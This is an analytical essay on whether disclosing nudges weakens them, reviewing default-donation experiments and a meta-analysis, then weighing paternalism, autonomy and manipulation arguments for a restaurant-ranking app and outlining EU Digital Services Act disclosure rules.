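The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that nudges "work best in the dark". He also thought people should be able to unmask a nudge, so his view implied a trade-off between respecting people and influencing them.

Disclosing a nudge could weaken it, because people who learn that someone is steering them may feel reactance and do the opposite, or may make the choice they would have made without the nudge. But a default works partly because people take it as a recommendation, and a message that explains the default could make the recommendation clearer. Disclosure could therefore strengthen or weaken a nudge on balance, so researchers have tested its effect.

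### A default donation with three kinds of disclosure

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) ran one of the more careful tests with real money in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*. The working-paper version describes a session with 214 students in Rotterdam. Each student received €10, decided how much to give to a climate protection fund, and kept the rest. The fund would use the donations to buy and retire carbon emission permits.

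The researchers divided the students at random into five groups. The first group saw an empty box and typed in an amount. The other four saw a button with a donation of €8 already filled in, next to a second button for choosing a different amount. Of these four groups, one saw nothing else, one read that the preselected value "might have an influence on your decision", one read that it was "meant to encourage higher contributions", and one read both statements.

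| What students saw | People | Average donation | Gave something | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 45 | €1.67 | 47% | 0% |
| €8 default, no message | 46 | €3.24 | 74% | 20% |
| €8 default, influence disclosed | 43 | €2.49 | 67% | 7% |
| €8 default, purpose disclosed | 39 | €2.92 | 72% | 15% |
| €8 default, both disclosed | 41 | €2.85 | 66% | 17% |

The default almost doubled the average donation. None of the messages significantly changed its effect, and Bruns and colleagues conclude that a default can be transparent and still work.

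The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable loss. Disclosing only the influence cut the gain from the default from €1.57 to €0.82, which was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Because donations varied so much, the true effect of that message could be anything from about €2.00 less to €0.50 more, so it could have eliminated the default's effect entirely. The two messages that mentioned the purpose did better, as predicted, but these differences could also be due to chance.

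### Whether disclosure provokes reactance

After the students had chosen, Bruns and colleagues asked whether the default felt manipulative, threatened their freedom or made them angry. They used a standard questionnaire to measure how prone each student was to reactance in general. The messages didn't make the default feel more threatening or annoying, and students prone to reactance responded to them much like everyone else.

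Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, suspected that an overall average might hide reactance in some people. They ran a similar experiment online with 623 adults, who divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation. One in ten decisions was carried out with real money. Some people saw the full €10 preselected for donation, and some of them also read that the amount had been preselected, based on scientific findings, to maximise donations.

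Average donations didn't fall when the researchers disclosed the default. People gave an average of €4.27 without the disclosure and about €4.90 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who saw no default gave €4.13, so the undisclosed default had hardly raised the average, and there was little effect for disclosure to remove.

The results look different for people who took longer than the median time to decide, of whom 13% kept the €10 default without a disclosure message and about 30% kept it with one. About a quarter of faster people kept it either way, perhaps because many didn't read the message. Slower people prone to reactance were less likely to keep the default, with or without the message. They also tended to give less than other slow deciders, but only when the message was in bold.

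So reactance may exist without showing up in the average, because other people respond to the same message by giving more. The evidence for this is tentative, because the researchers couldn't assign people to be fast or slow. Reading a message also takes time, so the slow group that saw a message may contain different kinds of people from the slow group that didn't.

### What 23 publications show together

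*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest summary of such experiments. It combines 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Each effect compares a disclosed nudge with the same nudge undisclosed, and is measured in Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

Disclosed nudges were slightly more effective at changing behaviour than covert ones, with a g of 0.12 and a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.23. Disclosure had no detectable effect on perceptions, such as whether people felt free, were satisfied with their choice or trusted whoever had set up the nudge. The estimates for these outcomes were all between 0.04 and 0.09, and the true effects could be zero.

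Taken at face value, this contradicts Bovens. But the evidence for an actual benefit is fragile:

- **Mostly defaults.** Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, or 88%. For nudges that changed the information people saw, the estimate for behaviour was −0.06, based on nine effects, and could be zero.
- **Hardly any field studies.** All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, usually with little or nothing at stake. The two field studies, both on food, gave a combined g of 0.02.
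- **Requests for help.** The benefit was concentrated in a mixed category of topics, where g was 0.23. Several studies in that category used messages that explicitly asked people to help the researchers. For the environment, health and charity, the estimates were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02.
- **Conflicting corrections.** Two corrections for publication bias turned the benefit into −0.09 and −0.04, both compatible with zero. A third raised it to 0.40.

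The benefit of disclosure also disappears in the studies that included a group with no nudge, which lets researchers measure how much covert and disclosed nudges each changed behaviour. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects. This comparison uses less data, so a small benefit could go undetected, but the result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that disclosure generally makes nudges ineffective.

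An experiment in a real workplace, published since then, appears to favour disclosure strongly. In *Defaults at Work* (Celis, Dirix and colleagues, 2025), a researcher raised the adjustable desks in some departments of a Belgian government office to standing height every evening. Employees stood for 1.82% of the observed time before the experiment, 4.93% when nobody had explained the raised desks, and 11.25% in a later phase, when the purpose was known.

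The comparison is biased against the covert version, though, because the disclosed phase always came second, after employees had spent a week with raised desks and received an email about the aim. Each desk also had a sign asking people to leave it at standing height, which is a request as well as a disclosure. The experiment shows that an office can be open about a default and still get people to stand, but it doesn't show that openness caused the increase.

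### What a disclosure adds besides transparency

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed many of the same experiments and agreed that disclosure rarely reduces a nudge's effect. But Michaelsen doubts that the experiments have tested Bovens's idea, because researchers seldom confirm that a message made people aware of the nudge. In several studies that did check, at most about half of participants could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it.

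People may also notice a nudge without any help. In one experiment, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected without a message, and almost 60% did with one. The message therefore made only about 27 more people in every 100 aware of the default. If a fifth of those people then rejected it, the share who kept the default would fall by about 5 percentage points, which an experiment with 100 people per group would almost certainly miss.

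Michaelsen's second objection is that a disclosure message can itself act as a nudge. Paunov and colleagues reused one of their earlier disclosures and showed it to some people without the default. The message alone influenced people at least as much as the default alone, and the two together had a larger effect than either. So when a disclosed nudge works as well as a covert one, disclosure may have weakened the original nudge while the wording of the message made up for the loss.

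The usual set-up makes this more likely. In many of the experiments, the nudge encourages people to answer extra survey questions, and the disclosure explains that doing so would help the research. Many participants come from online panels where researchers approve their work and payment. They have a reason to comply that a diner using a restaurant app doesn't have.

Michaelsen still thinks that this many experiments would have detected it if disclosure had made people object strongly. That seems right for the mild nudges they tested, but the results are less reassuring about messages that reveal something users would mind, such as a commission.

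### When disclosure weakens a nudge

The clearest evidence that disclosure can weaken a nudge comes from an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, in which participants could give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. Michaelsen reports that 62% gave something when the default was undisclosed and 50% did when it was disclosed. Among the experiments on defaults with real consequences, this was the only one in which disclosure reduced the effect.

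Two other exceptions involve nudges that people had more reason to resist. When Steffel and colleagues asked people to imagine furnishing an apartment, disclosing the default made them choose fewer luxury extras but had no effect on environmentally friendly ones. In an experiment by Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, a message about what other people chose encouraged participants to pick a risky lottery, but less effectively when the researchers disclosed the nudge. Perhaps disclosure mainly weakens nudges towards things people don't want. If so, it would be a useful safeguard, because it would weaken commercial nudges and leave protective ones mostly intact. But the charity result doesn't fit this pattern well, and two or three exceptions are too few to establish it.

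In a summary published by IREF, a European think tank, the lottery study's two researchers argue more broadly that if people keep following a nudge when they know about it and how it works, this is a sign that they don't object to it.

In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) asked 1,518 people in the UK whether they consented to being nudged, then set a default charity donation for everyone, regardless of their answer. The default worked as well on people who had refused consent as on those who had given it. People can evidently follow a nudge they object to, so a high rate of compliance after disclosure doesn't prove that users approve.

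People also care about when they find out about a nudge. Michaelsen's review includes studies in which disclosing a default upfront did not harm the reputation of whoever set it, and others in which people thought worse of whoever set it when they learned about it afterwards. A travel app that moves B to the top without telling users, even for good reasons, may therefore lose trust if a newspaper later explains the practice. In surveys, people say they prefer open nudges to hidden ones, but most of these surveys compare different methods, such as automatic enrolment and an information leaflet, so the answers could reflect a preference for leaflets rather than for openness.

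### Voluntary and mandated disclosure

The reason for a disclosure can matter as much as its content. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments in which people chose the length of a research study they would take part in. The page offered five length categories, with 11 to 13 minutes preselected, and the pay was the same for all of them. Some people read a message that explained the default and said the law required the explanation. Others read the same message, except that it said the explanation was voluntary.

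| Message | Kept the default, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the default | 60.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation described as required | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| Explanation described as voluntary | 94.3% | 71.4% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference because the voluntary message appeared in large type with a brightly coloured frame. Afterwards, 89% of the people who saw it could identify the purpose of the default, compared with 42% of those who saw the mandated message. In the second experiment, the two messages were equally prominent, and about 80% or more of each group understood the purpose. The voluntary message still did better by 19 percentage points, but with fewer than 60 people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

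These participants mostly understood the disclosure, which answers one of Michaelsen's objections. The other objection still applies, because the researchers stood to benefit from the option they had preselected. Paunov and colleagues expect the result not to carry over to commercial or political defaults that conflict with people's interests.

For a platform, the practical difference may be only in the wording. A company that must disclose its ranking rules by law doesn't have to mention the law in its message, and could present the same facts as a courtesy. This might make users more willing to follow the ranking. The operator may benefit from this openness, but higher compliance is good for users only if the nudge itself is good for them.

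### From defaults to rankings

Almost nobody has tested disclosure on a ranked list. Michaelsen's review contains one such experiment, by Zhuo and colleagues, who listed products in order of carbon footprint to encourage greener shopping. Among 1,219 participants in the UK, telling people about the order made no detectable difference to what they chose. This is also one of the studies in which around half of participants or fewer passed the comprehension check, so many of them may not have taken in the message.

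The closest evidence from real purchases comes from two field studies in which shops put healthier products where customers would notice them more easily. Disclosing the placement didn't change its effect. Putting a snack beside the till is reasonably similar to putting a restaurant at the top of a screen, but a snack costs little, and few people would feel manipulated by where a shop puts healthy food.

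People can also do less about a ranking than about a default once they know about it. Someone who learns that a page has preselected an €8 donation can see the alternatives and pick another amount, but learning that an app has moved restaurant B up doesn't show them what the list looked like before or which restaurants dropped out of sight. Paunov and colleagues point out that users may be well aware of a preselected option and still not know how the recommender chose the set it came from.

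The reasons position matters suggest what disclosure might do, although this is a prediction rather than a finding. Users who know why B is first still have to scroll to see the other options, so disclosure should not remove the part of the effect that Ursu traced to the effort of scrolling. Some users also treat first place as advice, and the stated reason could change how much they trust it. "First because it's ten minutes away" gives the traveller a good reason to choose B. "First because it pays us more" should give them a reason to look further, but "sponsored" labels on Zomato brought advertisers more calls.

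To test whether a nudge works and whether it still works when disclosed, researchers would need four versions of the restaurant list. Two would keep the original order and two would put restaurant B first, and one of each pair would carry a message. In the original order, the message could say only that B has the shortest journey, which would show how far the information persuades people on its own. With B first, the message would add that the app had moved B up for that reason. Researchers would also ask everyone, including people who had seen no message, why the first restaurant was first.

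Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 40% of people choose B in the original order and 50% do when the app moves it to the top without telling them. If disclosure halved that gain, 45% would choose B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point drop, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each of the two groups that see B first, one with the disclosure and one without. A typical user study, with 100 to 200 people, would probably find no difference from disclosure even if it halved the effect of the nudge.

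## Paternalism and autonomy: the arguments for and against hidden help

Suppose a large experiment showed that travellers had better evenings when an app silently moved restaurant B to the top of the list. Some people would still object. A traveller could enjoy the dinner but still resent the app for secretly steering them towards it.

Seddik's *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of AI and Recommender Systems* describes a scheme by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi that separates the two reactions. A recommender can wrong people by lowering their utility or violating their rights, either immediately or by creating a risk for later. Ranking by commission immediately lowers the traveller's utility. Silently promoting B raises it, so an objection has to concern the traveller's rights or the risk that an operator who learns to steer people for their own good will later do it for profit.

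### Some restaurant has to come first

The best-known defence of nudging starts from Thaler and Sunstein's claim that no design is neutral. For the restaurant app, it runs:

1. The app has to list the restaurants in some order.
2. Every order influences what people choose.
3. An influence that leaves people better off, as judged by themselves, is preferable to one that serves profit or follows chance.
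4. So the app should use the order that leaves people better off, as judged by themselves.

Critics mostly attack the step from the first two premises to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue similarly that a setting that happens to influence people differs from a person who intends to influence them, because only the person can be responsible for the influence.

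Jones harms the rival, whereas the app would help the traveller, so the example shows only that inevitability is not a justification by itself. The justification must rest mainly on the benefit in the third premise.

Hausman and Welch (2010), quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), raise an objection that applies even to helpful nudges. They accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable, but they think that someone who does so on purpose still imposes their will on the chooser, even if the chooser would otherwise have been just as biased. They see a large difference in attitude between persuading people with facts, perhaps helped by a warm smile, and taking advantage of their inattention.

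The inevitability argument also doesn't cover every nudge. An app has to list its options in some order, but it doesn't need decoys, badges or grey boxes over tempting options, so those need a separate defence. Sometimes even the order can be fairly neutral. Hansen and Jespersen mention ballots that list candidates in random order, which suits an election because the state shouldn't help anyone choose. But people open a restaurant app because they want help, and a random order of three restaurants would put B last a third of the time.

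Hansen and Jespersen describe a dilemma for designers who know that the order of options affects what people choose. If designers ignore the effect, people end up worse off than they need to be. If designers use it in ways that people can't see, they break a rule that Thaler and Sunstein themselves apply to subliminal advertising, which they reject as invisible and impossible to monitor.

### What the designer can know about the user

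The phrase "as judged by themselves" separates Thaler and Sunstein's programme from older kinds of paternalism, in which the helper decides what is good for people. It also creates a problem of knowledge:

1. To correct a mistake, a designer has to know what the user would have preferred without it.
2. The user's choices are poor evidence of this, because the case for nudging assumes that biases distort them.
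3. The user may have no settled preference to discover.
4. So the designer often can't tell a correction from a new distortion.

The third premise is the most damaging. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman points out that Thaler and Sunstein measure mistakes against people's "purified" preferences, meaning what they would want without errors of judgement. Yet behavioural economists, whose field inspired nudging, find that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives. A traveller might prefer A after looking at photos and B after looking at a map, and neither preference is obviously the real one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden have likewise criticised the idea of a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone person.

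According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Mark White, who wrote *The Manipulation of Choice*, holds that no outside observer can know a person's interests, which he defines as everything the person cares about. This definition makes his claim easier to defend but less useful. An app can know little of what a traveller cares about and still reasonably assume that they would want to know about a 40-minute journey.

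Rizzo and Whitman, two economists who criticise paternalism, would recognise that reply as an "appeal to obviousness", one of the "escape routes" for paternalists that they reject in their book, according to Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*. Other escape routes include shifting the burden of proof and arguing that choice architecture is inevitable. They have a point, since a designer may find it obvious that everyone wants a shorter journey. But a designer needs far less knowledge to show the journey time than to decide how much it should count.

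Bovens distinguishes easier cases from harder ones by what the nudge corrects. People may not know enough to reach their goal, never get round to acting, or give in to temptation. They may also avoid a decision because thinking about it is unpleasant, as with organ donation. In all these cases, a nudge can bring a choice into line with what the person wants overall. Bovens worries more about nudges that benefit society but leave the chooser worse off, and about people who believe they are exceptions to a general pattern.

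The exceptions matter most for an app that tries to prevent regret. Even if most people who choose an option regret it, including most of those in the narrowest group with good data, someone in that group can still correctly say that they won't. The traveller who loves riding the tram along the river is one example. If the app silently promotes B because most visitors hate the journey, this traveller doesn't get a chance to tell it that they are different.

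Defenders of nudging can reply that the knowledge problem isn't specific to nudges. Hansen and Jespersen note that anyone who makes policy for other people has to guess what they want. Sorting a list by rating also assumes that average opinion predicts the individual traveller's. The designer could ask users, but Hansen and Jespersen cite survey evidence that people's views on acceptable influence change with how abstractly the question is put. The knowledge problem therefore doesn't favour the existing order over one meant to protect against bias, but it does count against confident corrections of any kind and in favour of methods that let users weigh the options themselves.

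### Influence that people don't notice

Even a designer with perfect knowledge of the user would face the objection from autonomy:

1. People are autonomous only if they control their own deliberation.
2. A covert nudge changes a choice through a process that the person doesn't notice and so can't assess.
3. It is wrong to take this control away from people, even for their benefit.
4. So covert nudging is wrong, even when it gives people what they want.

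Wilkinson writes that the problem with manipulation is how it works, since people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway. He thinks it is worse than coercion in one respect, because it takes away control of the decision itself, whereas a tax changes people's options but leaves them to decide how to respond. Hausman and Welch compare a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine with a viewer who brushes their teeth because of a message hidden in a television programme. The driver has chosen from a restricted set of options, but the viewer hasn't really made a choice. Gingerich (2015) quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who sees "an element of insult" in Sunstein's advocacy of nudges.

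The same worry has entered the debate about digital services. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence decisions by targeting and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Such manipulation can cost people money, but the paper treats the threat to autonomy as the deeper harm. An app that waits until a traveller is tired and hungry to show the restaurant that pays the highest commission would fit this definition. An app that promotes B at the same moment is harder to classify, because it uses the same weakness to protect the traveller.

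Some of what people call manipulation isn't secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though they are obvious. Influence that bypasses reason also isn't always manipulative. Few people would object to someone dressing well for an interview, although it gives the employer little information about how that person usually dresses.

Two other accounts in the entry give clearer guidance on recommenders. In the first, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Attention can also fall short, when a person concentrates on something of little relevance. By this standard, printing the journey time in large type isn't manipulative, because the journey is relevant to the evening. The invented count of readers' favourites in the Brazilian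 book experiment is manipulative because it gave people a false belief, and Wilkinson calls deceit "the paradigm of manipulation".

In the second account, Michael Klenk describes manipulators as negligent. They use whatever method works, without caring whether it shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A system that optimises for taps fits this description closely. Its operator may not want to trick anyone, but if the system is built to favour any order that gets more taps, nobody has checked whether that order gives users a reason to tap.

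Wilkinson gives more weight to the designer's intentions. If an employer enrols staff in a pension but is happy for those with good reasons to opt out, the employer isn't trying to control them. An app could put B first with the same intention, leaving A clearly visible just below it for anyone who likes trams. An operator who kept adjusting the page until nearly everyone chose B would have a different intention, even if B were usually the better restaurant.

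### What defenders say about autonomy

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes the link between secrecy and lost autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy and can't simply infer this from the fact that it manipulates people. This seems right about the general capacity to run one's own life, which one nudged dinner doesn't take away. It is less convincing about the choice of dinner itself, since the traveller may have had no say in why B came first.

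In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer analyses a nudge as something in the environment that enables people to decide using a particular rule of thumb. Using a rule of thumb isn't necessarily bad reasoning. "Take the first place that looks good" is sensible for someone with one free evening if the order of the list is trustworthy. A designer may therefore exploit a user's reasoning even when that reasoning is sound.

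Sunstein replies more boldly in *The Ethics of Nudging* that autonomy often requires nudges, partly because they free people to spend their limited time and attention on what matters most to them. A traveller who had to study the ranking rules of every app would have less control over the holiday as a whole. Sunstein also agrees that manipulation, which he defines in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, can fail to respect their autonomy.

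The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a case that is harder for both sides. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would have been better if he had found an honest way to do it. Philosophers call an act "pro tanto" wrong when there is always some moral reason against it, even if stronger reasons can outweigh that one.

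If hidden help is pro tanto wrong, whether it is justified depends on how large the benefit is and whether there is an honest alternative. Wilkinson thinks a trace of manipulation is acceptable when lines painted on a road prevent crashes by making drivers feel they are going faster. He considers a nudge probably unethical if its means and intent are manipulative, the people nudged haven't agreed to it, and the benefit is not major. Three extra points of enjoyment at dinner are not a major benefit. Experiments so far also give little sign that disclosure destroys the effect of mild nudges, so an operator who wants to help has an honest alternative and little reason to hide the nudge.

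### A different list for every user

A cafeteria shows everyone the same shelves, but a recommender can give each user a different list and use their response to change it before the next visit. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for this personalised and constantly updated influence. The argument is that hidden influence is a more serious problem in a recommender than in a cafeteria because people are less likely to notice it, and so less able to resist it. People often notice influence by comparing what they see with what others see, or with what they saw before, and a list made for one person at one moment gives them little to compare. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) similarly argues that information technology makes manipulation much easier and its effects potentially more debilitating.

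But personalisation also offers the best answer to the knowledge problem. An app that has learned that one traveller loves trams can leave A at the top for that person and promote B for everyone else. A nudge that fits the individual more closely is less likely to push them in the wrong direction, but it is also harder for anyone else to check.

De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist even if it isn't transparent, which gives defenders of hidden nudges another reply. For example, a traveller who always sorts restaurants by distance avoids the app's re-ranking without ever learning about it. An operator could help such people by keeping a sort button on every page. The reply is weaker if the system also identifies which users never press the button.

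### Whether help stops people learning

Another objection concerns how nudges affect people over time. White argues in Policy Options that nudges deny people the chance to learn from bad decisions. Policymakers then keep seeing mistakes that seem to need fixing, so each intervention encourages more. *Behavioral economics and paternalism* summarises the objection as "Life is a movie, not a snapshot". Bovens calls the possible result infantilisation, a loss of responsibility for one's own welfare. He compares nudging to a teacher raising her voice, which works at first but may mean she has to shout louder every term.

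Bovens also describes the opposite possibility, that people who keep choosing the healthy snack may come to like it and then choose it without help. He considers the question empirical but hard to test, because if passive people and paternalistic policies appeared together, either could have caused the other.

The objection is weaker for choices of places than for choices about saving or diet, because visitors often can't see their mistake and most won't choose a restaurant in that city again. They could still learn a general habit, such as checking the journey time, but a silent re-ranking doesn't teach it.

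### How visible a nudge has to be

Openness should help if secrecy is the problem, but philosophers disagree about how much is enough. Thaler and Sunstein borrow the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend in public. They recommend it for private organisations too. An app that silently promoted B could pass, because its operator could defend the practice if a journalist asked, and the principle doesn't require anyone to tell the traveller.

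Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. "Type interference transparency" means announcing the use of a certain kind of influence, for example with a line in an app's terms of service that reads "we may reorder results to help you choose". "Token interference transparency" means that people can recognise each particular use of it. A government that announced it would use subliminal images against obesity would provide the first kind but not the second, because viewers still couldn't tell whether a given programme contained images of people happily eating carrots or an advertisement for the party in power.

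An arrangement passes Bovens's token test if a watchful person *could* work out what it is for and complain. A sign beside every shelf would be enough, but the test doesn't require one. He considers leaving detection to experts with special equipment, but thinks people also want to be able to unmask manipulation themselves. The test protects minorities who never wanted the help, even when a majority has voted for it.

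Whether a restaurant list passes this test depends on what the page shows. If it shows ratings, a watchful traveller can see that a restaurant rated 4.4 is listed above one rated 4.7, and infer that something other than ratings decided the order. If the page is headed "recommended for you" and gives no ratings, the traveller can't infer this from the same order. With or without ratings, the traveller can't tell that the app has removed a restaurant. An outside auditor wouldn't fully satisfy Bovens's standard, because ordinary users still couldn't check for themselves.

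### Hansen and Jespersen's grid

Hansen and Jespersen add a second question, about the kind of thinking a nudge affects. They argue that all nudges influence automatic thinking, which is fast and needs no attention. Some affect only this kind of thinking, as when people eat less from a smaller plate without deciding to. Others also influence reflective thinking by changing what people notice or which facts they start from. They call a nudge transparent if the people affected can reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from encountering it.

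The two questions together give four types, each with its own duties for the designer.

| Type | An example from Hansen and Jespersen | What the designer owes people | In a restaurant app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, reflective | "Look right" painted on London streets | Responsibility for a mild disturbance | A visible note that A is 40 minutes away |
| Transparent, automatic | Relaxing music as passengers board a plane | A public defence if asked, and an easy way to complain | A pre-selected booking that nobody could miss |
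| Hidden, automatic | Smaller plates in a cafeteria | Active disclosure and, possibly, general consent | A silent re-ranking, for someone who always takes the first result |
| Hidden, reflective | Wording medical risks to favour one treatment | Individual consent each time, or no nudge | A decoy, or a description of A that omits the journey |

Hansen and Jespersen set the strictest rule for the last type, with an exception only for enforcing important laws that protect other people. The rule is strict because the person being influenced is held responsible for the choice. A patient choosing between two treatments feels that the decision is their own, and others treat it that way, although the doctor's wording may have determined it. The traveller's case is similar but milder. After a poor evening at A, they may blame themselves for the choice, although the app chose which facts they compared.

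Warning labels are the easiest of the protective designs to classify. A label such as "40 minutes away" prompts the traveller to think and has an obvious purpose, so it belongs in the first row.

**Hiding** an option behind a notice and a "show" button is also transparent, provided that the notice explains why the option is hidden. But this design fits both of the first two rows of the table. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, some people seem to have heeded the warning, while others apparently just avoided the extra click. Removing the restaurant without a notice would put the design in the bottom half of the table.

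**Re-ranking** is hard to classify because the same list can require different things of the designer depending on how each user reads it. Someone who taps the first result out of habit isn't reflecting, so a silent change of order belongs in the third row, where Hansen and Jespersen put rearranged cafeterias. But Ursu's hotel data suggest that position mainly affects which options people look at, and that they then judge those options much as usual. If a traveller carefully compares the top few restaurants, the new order has changed the starting point of their deliberation, so it belongs in the fourth row, where general consent isn't enough.

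Hansen and Jespersen admit that some nudges fall into grey areas. They also disagree with Bovens about the cafeteria. He thinks it passes his test because a watchful customer could notice the arrangement, but they class it as hidden because a typical customer wouldn't. An operator who applied the stricter view would announce every protective re-ranking. Hansen later tightened the definition of transparency in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, so that people must also be able to infer who designed the nudge. People can infer the purpose and method of a badge that reads "10 minutes away", but not that the city's tourist office asked for it.

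### Why openness can be an excuse

Transparency has its own critics, and their main argument also has a simple form:

1. A disclosure protects only people who notice it, understand it and can act on it.
2. People who are tired, hurried or new to a city need protection most and are least likely to do these things.
3. The designer could often remove the problem for everyone.
4. So disclosing a bad design is no substitute for fixing it.

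The first premise matters in practice, because many participants in the experiments that Michaelsen reviewed didn't take in the disclosure. In a made-up example, 1,000 travellers choose whatever comes first unless a message changes their mind. A is worth 3 points to 900 of them and 8 points to the other 100, who love the tram. B is worth 6 points to everyone. A quarter of each group understands the message and acts on it. The table compares three designs with the original list, which had A first and no message.

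| Design | Gain for the 900 | Loss for the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, with a message that the order ignores the journey | 225 × 3 = 675 | 0 | +675 |
| B first, no message | 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 100 × 2 = 200 | +2,500 |
| B first, with a message explaining why | 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 75 × 2 = 150 | +2,550 |

The message alone harms nobody, but it helps only attentive people and leaves three-quarters of the larger group with the worse dinner. Changing the order alone helps nearly everyone but harms the minority. If the two groups were equal in size, the totals would be 375 points for the message alone, 500 for the new order alone and 750 for both, so adding a message to the new order is worth more when tastes differ more. These totals leave out the wrong of hidden influence, which would count further against changing the order without a message.

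Disclosure can also serve as an excuse. An operator who has written "results may reflect commercial interests" at the bottom of the page can tell dissatisfied users they were warned. Thaler and Sunstein's view of subliminal advertising suggests an answer, since they don't think announcing it would make it acceptable. The wording can also do harm. Michaelsen proposes that a message meant to counter manipulation should at least tell people that a nudge is meant to influence them and towards what, but warns that a message phrased to pressure people could itself be manipulative.

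Supporters of transparency can reply that disclosures help people who never read them. A few watchful users, journalists or rival companies can expose a bad ranking, and operators who expect this have a reason to behave better. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar practical argument for the publicity principle, saying that a government with an indefensible policy risks embarrassment when the policy becomes public. This scrutiny works best when the disclosure is specific enough for an outsider to check.

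### Boosts and consent in advance

A boost avoids several of these objections. Its purpose is open and people can decline it, so it doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. Its designer also needs to know little about the user. The habit of checking the journey time is as useful to a tram lover, who will look forward to the ride, as to someone with sore feet. Travellers can also use the skill in other cities. But a boost places even more of the burden on the user than a disclosure does, and tips and coaching brought little benefit in the search experiments.

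The other middle position is to let people choose their own nudges. Bovens has little objection to people rearranging their own fridge to make the carrots easier to reach. He thinks taking a carrot later isn't fully autonomous, but the person set up the arrangement autonomously. He says much the same about someone who chooses a partner who nudges them, or who chooses an employer that openly describes itself as paternalistic. Wilkinson thinks a nudge may manipulate people who agree to it without violating their autonomy. He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad of automatic enrolment.

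A travel app could offer a setting such as "move places more than 20 minutes away down the list". Travellers who turn it on choose the standard themselves, which eases the knowledge problem, and they know about the influence in advance. Turning on the setting is stronger consent than accepting the terms of service, which at most approves nudging in general. The consent is limited to the setting's stated purpose, so a traveller who asked for shorter journeys hasn't agreed to let the app use the setting to keep visitors out of the old town.

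Somebody still has to decide whether the setting starts on or off, and that default is itself a nudge. The app could avoid setting a default by asking everyone once and requiring an answer. Hausman and Welch regard such "mandated choice" as a way to counteract people's weaknesses without pushing them towards any one option. Hansen and Jespersen likewise approve of asking people who apply for a driving licence to answer yes, no or "undecided" on organ donation. But this adds another question to the screen, and an app that asked about every possible nudge would use up the attention that Sunstein wants to save.

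Consent given in advance can also conflict with what people want later. A traveller might set a 20-minute limit on Monday, then read about A on Friday and want to go there. The limit might be protecting them from temptation, or they might have learned something that changed their mind, and the app has no way to distinguish the two. If preferences have no stable core, there may be no fact about which day's judgement was the true one. The app could keep A on the list with a note that reads "lower because of your 20-minute limit" and a button to ignore the limit tonight. The earlier decision would still affect the ranking, but the traveller could overrule it.

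## What the law requires platforms to disclose and forbids them to do

EU law requires many platforms to explain how they rank results and to label paid placements, and it forbids deceptive design. No law requires an app to offer the traveller a 20-minute limit or a button to ignore it. The main EU rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Its definition of a recommender system covers any automated method a platform uses to suggest information or decide its order, including the order of search results.

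### Which travel services the DSA covers

The DSA's basic rules on design and ranking apply to online platforms, which store information for their users and show it to the public. A site where restaurants post pages and diners post reviews would normally count as one. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt, so many new restaurant apps don't have to follow these rules.

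Stricter rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's list of them, updated on 6 November 2026, includes Booking.com and Google Maps but not Airbnb or Tripadvisor. Google reports 275.6 million monthly EU users for Maps.

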